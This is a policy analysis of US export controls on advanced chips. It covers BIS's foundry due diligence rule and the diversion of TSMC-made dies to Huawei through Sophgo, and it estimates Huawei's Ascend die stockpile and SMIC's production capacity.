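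Authorised designers have not gone through this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of US partner countries, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be in a D:5 country or Macau. They must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry will pass to BIS.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion in 2029.

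Alternatively, a packaging company that BIS has approved can make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24, among them TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor.

The rule estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the number that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the figure for TSMC's 7 nm process, an Ascend 910C die of 665 square millimetres would have about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit of 30 billion. Splitting the circuit into smaller dies in one package does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds their counts together. Two dies of 200 square millimetres would have a combined count of 36 billion, which is still over the limit.

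This makes it hard to disguise a large accelerator as a weak one, because the foundry knows the chip's area even if the customer lies about what the chip does. A customer that takes unpackaged dies to a packager of its own choosing also cannot use either of the transistor tests. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence for dies like those that ended up with Huawei.

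### The forms and the quarterly reports

The rule creates new records only for authorised designers. Every quarter, the foundry must send BIS each designer's name and address, a vetting form, and a description of the relevant chips it sold, including product names and quantities. The first reports covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and were due by the end of May. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they work with far more designers and packagers.

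The vetting form covers whether the customer is a genuine business and whether it or anyone else in the transaction appears on a US screening list. It also covers signs of diversion, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the reports are meant to give BIS direct visibility, so that it no longer depends solely on what designers tell foundries. The reports cover only part of the market. Foundries don't have to report on chips for approved designers, so Nvidia's enormous orders do not appear. Chips from designers that are not authorised also go unreported if they pass the transistor-count test. When an authorised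 designer is approved, reporting on its chips stops, so BIS knows less about how many chips the company buys, although it knows more about the company itself.

The quantities in a foundry's report are the most useful part for counting chips, and they may be right even when other entries are false. If a front company in Taiwan posed as an independent designer, the foundry would report the wrong owner but still report how many dies it had sold.

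### The deadlines of 2026

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have it only if it had applied to become approved, and would lose it 180 days after applying. Six days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected the delay to lead to 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers.

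A designer that applies on the last day can therefore remain authorised until late June 2027. The 180 days spare honest companies an interruption while BIS considers their applications, but could also give a front company time to receive some wafers before BIS finishes checking who owns it.

The November 2026 rule made a larger change by removing both transistor tests for many designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers can no longer use the tests if they are located, or their ultimate parent is headquartered, in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in any of the five countries the rule added. 이 says the rule aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small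 enough to pass the tests. Smaller chip designers had been the main users of the tests. 이 also expects Korean industry to suffer, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

The change affects many chips that have little to do with AI. A Chinese designer cannot become approved or authorised, so if TSMC makes a 7 nm phone processor for one, the presumption can no longer be rebutted and TSMC needs a licence to deliver the processor to China, however weak it is. The same now applies to Chinese accelerators below the 3A090 thresholds, which TSMC could previously deliver without a licence if they passed a transistor test. Weak accelerators from foreign foundries should therefore start to appear in licence files, if the foundries know who their customers are.

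### Whether BIS has enforced the rule

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether a foundry that ignored the rule would be breaking the law. The rule defines which chips a foundry must treat as 3A090 chips, but the requirement to get a licence for them comes from other parts of the regulations. For shipments to most countries, that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

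In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, argued that this decision had accidentally made the foundry rule ineffective, so that a foundry could again make advanced chips for an unvetted intermediary in a third country. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, which is what would make a foundry check an unfamiliar customer.

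Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two other senators had asked in June for tighter rules to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The concern was bipartisan. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to state clearly that the rule was in effect, in a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). He thought many companies already behaved as though it was, but feared that the industry might adopt the looser reading or use it as a defence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also thought the rule was in effect.

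They were probably right about that, since BIS would hardly have extended a deadline under the rule in April 2026 if it thought the rule was no longer in force. But this does not answer Warren's objection, because a classification rule can remain in force after the licence requirement behind it has lapsed.

The November rule closes the gap for countries where 3A090 chips need a licence, including China and the five additions, but may leave it open elsewhere. It repeals the worldwide licence requirement, and BIS mentions no separate one for foundries in its summary. If there is none, a foundry that sells dies to an unvetted designer in Taiwan must still presume that they are 3A090 chips, but 3A090 chips need no licence there. Foundries would also have less reason to collect forms and send reports, since the benefit of having an authorised customer is not needing a licence.

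BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty under the rule. The best evidence of compliance would be the quarterly reports, which are confidential. But US law requires the Commerce Department to give such information to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee on request. Warren used this power to ask for every report and vetting form since May 2025, and for the number of licence applications under the rule.

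### Which routes leave which records

The table applies the rules of December 2026 to eight routes. "Recorded" means that the rules should ordinarily produce the record. "If honest" means that the record depends on someone revealing what they have a reason to hide. "Never" means that no record is normally produced, although an informant or a court order could still reveal the chip. For end-use checks, "recorded" means only that BIS has enough information to request a visit. The last column covers foundries' quarterly reports and sellers' reports under the November rule.

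| Route | Licence file | Shipment filing | End-use check | Voluntary disclosure | Report to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with Nvidia GPUs, from Texas to an Irish company | Never | Recorded | Recorded | Never | Never |
| Nvidia GPU, from Taiwan to an Irish company | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Nvidia GPU, from Taiwan to a US company in Malaysia | Never | Never | Recorded | Never | Recorded |
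| Nvidia GPU, from Taiwan to a Malaysian company under licence | Recorded | Never | Recorded | Never | Never |
| TSMC die for a genuine authorised designer | Never | Never | Recorded | Never | Recorded |
| TSMC die for a front company posing as an authorised designer | If honest | Never | If honest | If honest | Recorded |
| Ascend with SMIC dies, sold outside China | If honest | Never | If honest | If honest | Never |
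| Ascend with SMIC dies, used in China | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

An Nvidia GPU shipped from Taiwan to Ireland leaves as little trace in US export records as a Huawei Ascend chip in China, though it does appear in Nvidia's sales records.

An Ascend with SMIC dies does not appear in the licence files, even though, on BIS's reading, the law required several applications. SMIC is a foundry under the due diligence rule, its 7 nm process is well within the presumption, and Huawei can be neither approved nor authorised. SMIC should therefore apply for a licence each time it delivers dies to Huawei. An entry of "if honest" would be wrong because dishonesty does not explain the missing record. Huawei sells the chips openly. To apply, SMIC would have to accept that Washington may regulate a delivery between two Chinese companies, request a licence that BIS would almost certainly refuse,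 and risk punishment at home for complying.

The other columns are empty for simpler reasons. The chip never enters the United States, so there is no US export to declare. US officials have no licence or filing from which to select it for a check, and they could not visit without the Chinese government's consent. Voluntary disclosure reduces the penalty, but that is little incentive for a company that the United States has already cut off and cannot easily fine. Foundries owe quarterly reports only on authorised designers, so SMIC would have nothing to report about Huawei even if it fully complied with the rule.

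## Tracing and counting the TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Foundries had no duty to report customers' orders to BIS when Huawei obtained its largest known supply of foreign-made dies. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made between two and three million logic dies that matched a Huawei design and very probably went to Huawei. The diversion became known only after a Canadian laboratory took apart one of Huawei's accelerators. Huawei built much of its Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 from these dies, so counting the chips requires knowing how many dies TSMC delivered and how many Huawei still has.

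### Sophgo's orders

TSMC openly made the logic die of the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, when US rules forced it to stop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei then redesigned the die for SMIC's factories and called the new chip the Ascend 910B. Baidu and other large Chinese internet companies were reportedly receiving 910Bs from 2022, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

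The House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the orders now under investigation to 2023 and 2024. If heise online's earlier date is right, the first 910Bs must have had dies from somewhere else, presumably SMIC.

The customer was Sophgo, a Beijing company that designs AI processors and chips based on the open RISC-V instruction set. It is an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines and relies on TSMC's advanced processes. TechSpot, citing two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, says Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC as its own. Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* reports only that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched one in the 910B.

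In October 2024 the laboratory, TechInsights, found a TSMC die inside a 910B. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) quotes a Taiwanese official who said that TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to that customer and informed the US and Taiwanese authorities. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says more cautiously that one type of chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company.

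Within weeks, in November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips made at 7 nm or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and several linked companies to the Entity List (*US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, South China Morning Post, 2025). BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule the same week.

### What the companies say

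TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said in a statement carried by The Edge Singapore that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rule change. Both statements could be literally true if Sophgo placed the orders and took delivery.

Sophgo issued an unqualified denial, saying that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Heise online points out that involvement would be commercially surprising, because losing TSMC as a supplier would seriously harm Bitmain.

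The public case against Sophgo consists of the match between Huawei's die and the one Sophgo ordered from TSMC, statements from unnamed sources, and BIS's decision to add Sophgo to the Entity List. No invoice or shipping record linking Sophgo to Huawei appears to have been published. The match is strong evidence, since two companies would not arrive at the same layout for a large AI processor by chance, but it doesn't show who handled the dies between TSMC and Huawei's packaging plant.

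Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. TechSpot adds that a small firm with links to bitcoin mining was an odd customer for a complex, expensive AI die. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC's answer that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips.

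That is a reasonable reply to the charge that TSMC should have known about Huawei, but a weaker one to Heim, because TSMC had the design files and knew that Sophgo was Chinese. However, BIS later accepted that foundries find it difficult to judge a chip's performance from such files.

### A penalty that has not arrived

In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The figure comes from a rule that lets BIS fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the regulations. BIS usually begins with a "proposed charging letter", which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

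BIS often settles for much less than the maximum penalty. In 2023, Seagate paid $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of disk drives shipped to Huawei. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and other items it had sent to Huawei, according to BIS (2026). By contrast, Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes a case in which BIS imposed the statutory maximum on shipments worth about $126 million.

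If TSMC's sales to Sophgo were worth $500 million, the penalty would be about $136 million at Seagate's ratio of penalty to sales, about $250 million at Bosch's and $1 billion at Applied Materials'. TSMC can point out that it reported the diversion itself.

No charge or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. The House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August. The Commerce Department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond when the Reuters journalist Alper asked about the committee's letter a few days later. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC names a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding, but the investigation could still be open, because an investigation without charges may not count as a proceeding.

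In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips, which seems to suggest that the matter was further along. But the committee cites the Reuters article from April, which concerned only a possible penalty.

Taiwan's government said in October 2024 that it respected US export controls and would make this clear to TSMC. After the report of a fine, the economy minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, said that TSMC obeyed the law and that his ministry had received no notice of a penalty.

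A charging letter would probably help with counting the chips by giving an official value for the orders, which at present is an outside estimate. TSMC says it has been answering the authorities' requests for information and documents, so US officials very likely know how many wafers it delivered. If so, the US government has good numbers for this group of missing chips but has not released them.

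### What a teardown can establish

To identify a die, a laboratory opens the package, removes the layers of the chip and measures its transistors and wiring under a microscope. These dimensions differ between foundries and between successive processes at the same foundry. TechInsights concluded that the main die in the 910B was made on N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process for high-speed chips.

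Heise online reports that the packaging closely resembled TSMC's CoWoS but that the analysts suspected a Chinese copy. This fits a scheme in which TSMC delivered bare dies and another company, probably in China, assembled them.

The process also helps to date the die. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC made the original Ascend 910 die on N7+, a different process. If both identifications are correct, the die in the 910B was not left over from the original chip, which counts against the innocent explanation that Huawei was using up stock from before September 2020. The match with Sophgo's order is further evidence against it. A teardown alone would date the die only loosely, since a process can stay in use for many years and a die can be stored for a long time before anyone packages it.

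TechInsights teardowns, reported by Bloomberg Law in October 2025, found TSMC dies in several 910Cs. It had been unclear for a while whether the 910C also used them. Tom's Hardware maintained that the 910C had a single logic die, made by SMIC, and no connection to TSMC, but most analysts now use Epoch AI's figure of two logic dies per 910C.

A handful of samples can set only a loose lower limit on the share of 910Cs that contain TSMC dies. If TechInsights had drawn ten 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in every one, it could be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of all 910Cs had them. With three samples, the figure would fall to 37 per cent. Real samples are also not random, because a laboratory examines whatever it can buy, which may come from a single production batch.

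Even an exact figure for the share of 910Cs that contain TSMC dies would not give the number of chips that do. If the share is 90 per cent, the number could be 100,000 or a million.

### Three published counts

Estimates of the total trace back to three sources. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to a CSIS passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. Heim put the number at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at more than 2.9 million.

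Members of Congress have since repeated these figures, which makes them look better supported than they are. The House committee's "nearly three million" is Heim's number, taken from a Reuters article. The letter published by the Senate Banking Committee refers to "potentially millions" of chips and cites the same article.

The officials' figure of "more than 2 million" is a minimum, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the other figures. But someone who believed the true figure was 2.9 million would be unlikely to describe it as more than 2 million. The officials may have had access to TSMC's records, which neither Heim nor SemiAnalysis is known to have seen.

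At an 80 per cent packaging yield, the difference of 900,000 dies would be enough for 360,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 280,000 H100e.

### Working back from the wafers

An independent calculation can start from the money. Epoch AI, like SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Dividing that by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers. Multiplying by the number of dies on each wafer, and by the share that work, gives the number of good dies:

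good dies = (total spending ÷ price per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

A wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the die's estimated area of 665 square millimetres gives 106 dies, but some of these would extend past the wafer's edge. A standard approximation for the number lost is πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. This gives about 26, which leaves 80 complete dies. The exact number depends on the shape of the die and the width of the cuts between dies.

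The wafer price is the least certain input. TSMC does not publish prices for individual processes, so $9,500 for a 7 nm wafer is an assumption. As a rough check, TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90.08 billion and shipments equivalent to 12.9 million 300 mm wafers give an average of about $7,000 per wafer. The 2025 average was about $8,200. These averages mix cheap wafers from old processes with very expensive 3 nm ones, and the revenue includes other services such as packaging. A 7 nm wafer probably costs more than the 2024 average, so $9,500 is plausible, but so are prices about $2,000 higher or lower.

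At $9,500 per wafer, $500 million buys about 52,600, with room for 4.2 million dies. For 2.9 million of them to work, the yield must be 69 per cent. The table shows how the required yield changes with the wafer price.

| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers bought | Dies before losses | Yield needed for 2.9 million | Yield needed for 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 71,400 | 5.7 million | 51% | 35% |
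| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 58% | 40% |
| $9,500 | 52,600 | 4.2 million | 69% | 48% |
| $11,000 | 45,500 | 3.6 million | 80% | 55% |
| $12,500 | 40,000 | 3.2 million | 91% | 63% |

Above about $13,800 a wafer, 2.9 million good dies would be impossible even if every one worked.

For such a large die, a 69 per cent yield implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre under the random-defect formula, e^(−AD). That is low, but TSMC had been making 7 nm-class chips for years by then. Huawei also uses some imperfect dies, which the formula counts as failures. Tom's Hardware reports that most Ascends ship with some of their computing units disabled. At the density of 0.2 used earlier as an illustration, $500 million would have bought only 1.1 million perfect dies.

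So the higher estimate passes the test over most of the likely price range, and the lower one also passes if the yield was worse.

The test is also not fully independent, because SemiAnalysis published both the $500 million and the 2.9 million figures and may have derived one from the other. If it did, the two would imply a sensible yield whether or not they were accurate. The reported penalty offers some outside support, since a maximum fine of $1 billion or more implies sales of at least $500 million. But Reuters reported the penalty about a week before SemiAnalysis published its estimate, so SemiAnalysis may have halved the penalty to get its sales figure.

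If the sales were worth $600 million, the total would be 3.5 million dies at the same price and yield. The $500 million figure may also be incomplete, because Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary.

The orders totalled some 52,600 wafers over two years, equal to only 0.4 per cent of what TSMC shipped in 2024 alone. A foundry could overlook a customer of that size, even one that was supplying most of the dies for China's leading AI chip.

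### How quickly Huawei used the stock

Huawei does not publish sales figures for its accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. In September 2025 they forecast that it would ship 805,000 that year, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They thought a widely reported figure of 200,000 was far too low. Epoch AI later estimated almost the same total for 2025, 800,000, but the two groups share some of their evidence.

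The 653,000 910Cs in 2025 needed two dies each, or 1,306,000. The other 152,000 chips needed one each if they were all 910Bs, which brings the 2025 total to 1.46 million dies. Treating all the 2024 chips as 910Bs adds 507,000, for a total of 1.97 million for the two years. If a third of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, the total would be about 170,000 higher.

Huawei must have used more dies than this, because some packages fail. CSIS's industry sources said about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, while Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent. The next table applies these rates to both models, on the provisional assumption that every die came from TSMC.

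| Share of packages that work | Dies used in 2024 and 2025 | Left from 2.9 million | Left from 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.97 million | 0.94 million | Almost none |
| 80% | 2.46 million | 0.44 million | Short by 0.46 million |
| 75% | 2.62 million | 0.28 million | Short by 0.62 million |

If TSMC delivered only 2 million dies, Huawei needed roughly half a million more from SMIC to ship as much as SemiAnalysis estimates. This is quite possible, since SMIC was making Ascend dies throughout. If TSMC delivered 2.9 million, Huawei could have shipped that much without SMIC's dies and still entered 2026 with several hundred thousand dies in stock.

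Some of the dies Huawei used came from SMIC, and each of those left one more TSMC die in storage, so the figures for leftover dies are minimums. The 440,000 dies in the middle row would make nearly 180,000 finished 910Cs, or about 137,000 H100e, if Huawei had enough memory for them.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months, or by June 2026. In Epoch AI's model, published in September 2026, Huawei uses up the last of its stockpile during that year. Both forecasts are based on production estimates, and nobody outside Huawei has reported direct evidence that the stock has run out.

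Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which allows a rough test of its claim. Those chips would require 1.08 million dies at an 80 per cent packaging yield. Huawei would then have used about 3.53 million dies in 910Bs and 910Cs from 2024 to 2026, about 630,000 more than the highest estimate of what it got from TSMC. If SMIC supplied about 630,000 of the dies, the TSMC stock would be gone by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI claims. If SMIC supplied a million, around 370,000 TSMC dies would remain.

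Most of the TSMC dies are probably now in finished chips. A few hundred thousand may remain as bare dies, which would be easy to hide because they take up very little space and draw no power. An inspector counting accelerators in data centres would miss them, but Huawei could turn them into working chips if it could get the memory.

### Other intermediaries

TSMC dropped Sophgo, and Pan (2025), in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*, reported that it had also ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a company in Singapore, after reviewing its clients. PowerAIR was the second company to come under public suspicion in the case. Its founders had registered it in September 2023, listing an office in a skyscraper in the financial district and engineering design and consultancy as its main business. It had no official website, and Pan could find no public phone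 number or email address.

These details are consistent with PowerAIR being a front company, but they do not prove that it ordered Ascend dies. Pan's sources said only that the review had exposed a potential breach of US export controls. There seems to be no estimate of PowerAIR's orders. If those orders were for the same die, it is unclear whether the published totals include them.

The House committee says TSMC has cut ties with other firms, which it does not name, over similar concerns. According to one of Pan's sources, TSMC's closer scrutiny also affected the Chinese AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex. Those companies design their own accelerators, and the tighter checks are not evidence that they were buying for Huawei.

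Whether Huawei still orders chips from TSMC through proxies is disputed. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that it did. They thought shell companies were having TSMC make the switch chips that connect the Ascends in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and that Huawei had also had its Kunpeng server processor made there, on a 5 nm process more advanced than the one used for the Ascend. They present this largely as their own belief. Neither chip would add to a count of accelerators, but having TSMC make them would free capacity at SMIC for Ascend dies, so Huawei could build more accelerators.

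There is no comparable public evidence of new Ascend dies from TSMC after October 2024. The Ascend 950's smaller dies suggest that Huawei no longer expected to have TSMC's yields. But the Sophgo orders went unnoticed for a year or more, so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring.

Some people in Washington thought the front-company route had reopened. In June 2026, former State Department official Chris McGuire warned that front companies could still order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). In August, the House committee asked BIS to brief its staff on whether any foundry's failure to follow the due diligence rule had allowed chips to be diverted. Neither BIS nor the committee appears to have published an answer.

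The route narrowed when BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, even of chips made on 16 nm and 14 nm processes that are about a decade old (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The pause threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. It would also stop an order like Sophgo's, because TSMC knew Sophgo was Chinese. A front company could still get through if TSMC fails to discover its Chinese ownership.

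## Estimating how many logic dies Chinese factories make

Without TSMC, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC for new Ascend dies, and neither company publishes how many SMIC delivers. An outsider can estimate the number by multiplying four others:

good dies per month = wafers started per month × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

The number of dies on a wafer follows from the size of the die, which a laboratory can measure. The other three inputs are much less certain.

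### From wafers to working dies

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, the approximation applied earlier to Sophgo's orders is

dies per wafer = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

A 300 mm wafer therefore holds 143 Ascend 950 dies of 400 square millimetres, compared with about 80 of the 910C's larger dies.

The yield formula, e^(−AD), requires a defect density D, which SMIC keeps secret. To illustrate how die size affects yield, Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, 18 per cent of 910C dies and 35 per cent of 950 dies would work.

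A wafer would then give 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies. Both chips use two dies, so that is enough for 7 or 25 packages, before any losses in packaging. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and the next table shows how the results change with other values.

| Assumed yield of the phone chip | Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² die | Yield, 400 mm² die | 910C packages per wafer | 950 packages per wafer |
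|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 8% | 23% | 3 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 7 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 34% | 52% | 14 | 37 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 60% | 74% | 24 | 53 |

Raising the phone chip's yield from 60 to 80 per cent quadruples the output of 910Cs but only slightly more than doubles the output of 950s. Huawei therefore had good reason to shrink its dies once TSMC stopped making them.

Because its die is smaller, the 950 gives Huawei more computing power per wafer than the 910C, even though each 950 is a weaker chip. In the 70 per cent case, a wafer of 910Cs provides about 5.5 H100e and a wafer of 950s about 12.5. If every die worked, the figures would be 31 and 36, so nearly all of the advantage comes from yield. However, Huawei needs more packages, and therefore more memory, to get the same computing power from 950s.

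Huawei had made a similar compromise before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the second generation of the Ascend 910, which Huawei redesigned for SMIC, had fewer active computing cores than the first. CSET thought the likely reason was either low yield, which forced Huawei to switch off more cores on a die of similar size, or limited capacity, which led it to choose a smaller die to get more from each wafer.

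### What analysts believe about yields

Switching off faulty cores can greatly change the result. The chance that a die has exactly one defect is AD × e^(−AD). At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, that is 31 per cent for a 910C die and 37 per cent for a 950 die. If Huawei could salvage half of those dies this way, the usable share would rise from 18 to 33 per cent for the 910C and from 35 to 54 per cent for the 950.

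This may be why banks' estimates for the older design are higher than 18 per cent. Wccftech quotes Mizuho analysts who put SMIC's Ascend yields at about 30 per cent in 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley gave the same figure for the 910B and expected 70 per cent by 2027. That seems optimistic for a factory without TSMC's machines, since it would match the yield TSMC needed to get 2.9 million dies from Sophgo's orders.

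The Ascend 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, N+3, while the 910 series uses the more established N+2. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several rounds with older machines. This technique is called multi-patterning, and each round is another chance for a defect or misalignment.

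In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on N+3. They found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process, but is more complex and has weaker process control. The 950 therefore may not have the same defect density as a chip made on N+2.

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimates that N+3 yields are around 20 per cent. If that is the yield for the Ascend 950's die, a wafer provides 14 packages, still twice as many as for the 910C in the 70 per cent case. The estimate is unlikely to be for the Kirin 9030, whose area is about 140 square millimetres. A process that spoiled four-fifths of such small chips would spoil 99 per cent of the 950's dies, and Huawei would need about a million wafers to meet its reported 2026 target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, the version with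 slower memory. That is more than anyone thinks SMIC can start in a year on its advanced lines.

### How many wafers SMIC can start

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative.

Other reports suggest that 45,000 wafers at 7 nm is too high. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, citing two people, puts China's total output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a total capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22 nm and below. If that is right, making 45,000 wafers at 7 nm would leave little or no capacity for the less advanced processes included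 in that total.

Part of the gap could be the difference between capacity and output, since a factory can install machines months before it runs them at full speed, but that would hardly explain a factor of more than two. Until better evidence appears, it makes sense to do the calculation with both 20,000 and 45,000.

SMIC's own accounts do not show how many advanced wafers it makes. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3 per cent of it. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so even 60,000 advanced 12-inch wafers a month would be only 12 per cent of that capacity. SMIC could therefore be running near full capacity whether or not its 7 nm lines were busy. Nikkei Asia says that SMIC does not describe any of its plants as advanced.

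The accounts do show that SMIC is expanding quickly. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that the company added 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in the second quarter. The forecast by Patel and colleagues requires only 15,000 more advanced wafers over a year. But the new capacity may not be for accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, spoke mainly of demand for the older kinds of chip that AI servers also need, such as power-management chips, which customers had booked through the end of 2027. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao gave a similar explanation for the record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion.

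SMIC's revenue allows a rough check. At $9,500 a wafer, the price assumed earlier for TSMC's 7 nm process, sales of 60,000 wafers a month would have brought in $1.71 billion in the quarter, or 54 per cent of SMIC's revenue, and sales of 20,000 would have brought in 18 per cent. The smaller share fits Zhao's account of the quarter better. This evidence is weak because SMIC may charge Huawei a different price, and some advanced lines may belong to companies that its accounts don't cover.

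### Huawei's factories and the machines to fill them

Huawei is also trying to make chips without SMIC. According to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce, Huawei was leading the development of three semiconductor plants at Guanlan, near its headquarters, including one of its own for 7 nm phone and Ascend chips. Construction of that plant was nearly complete, but full operation was still at least a year away because Huawei planned to rely on largely untested Chinese equipment.

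In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that Huawei's plants together could outproduce SMIC by 2026. Later accounts describe slower progress. Nikkei Asia found several Huawei-linked companies in southern China still preparing to make advanced chips, including PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants that could exceed SMIC's comparable lines "once fully operational". It also reports that their ownership is unclear.

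A second foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7 nm production. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 35 per cent yield, 3,000 wafers a month would provide 1.8 million Ascend 950 dies a year, so even a small line could make an estimate that covers only SMIC too low.

Foreign suppliers and customs services publish figures for the machines that chip factories need. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none in 2022. They also suspect that Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment to Huawei's network of plants.

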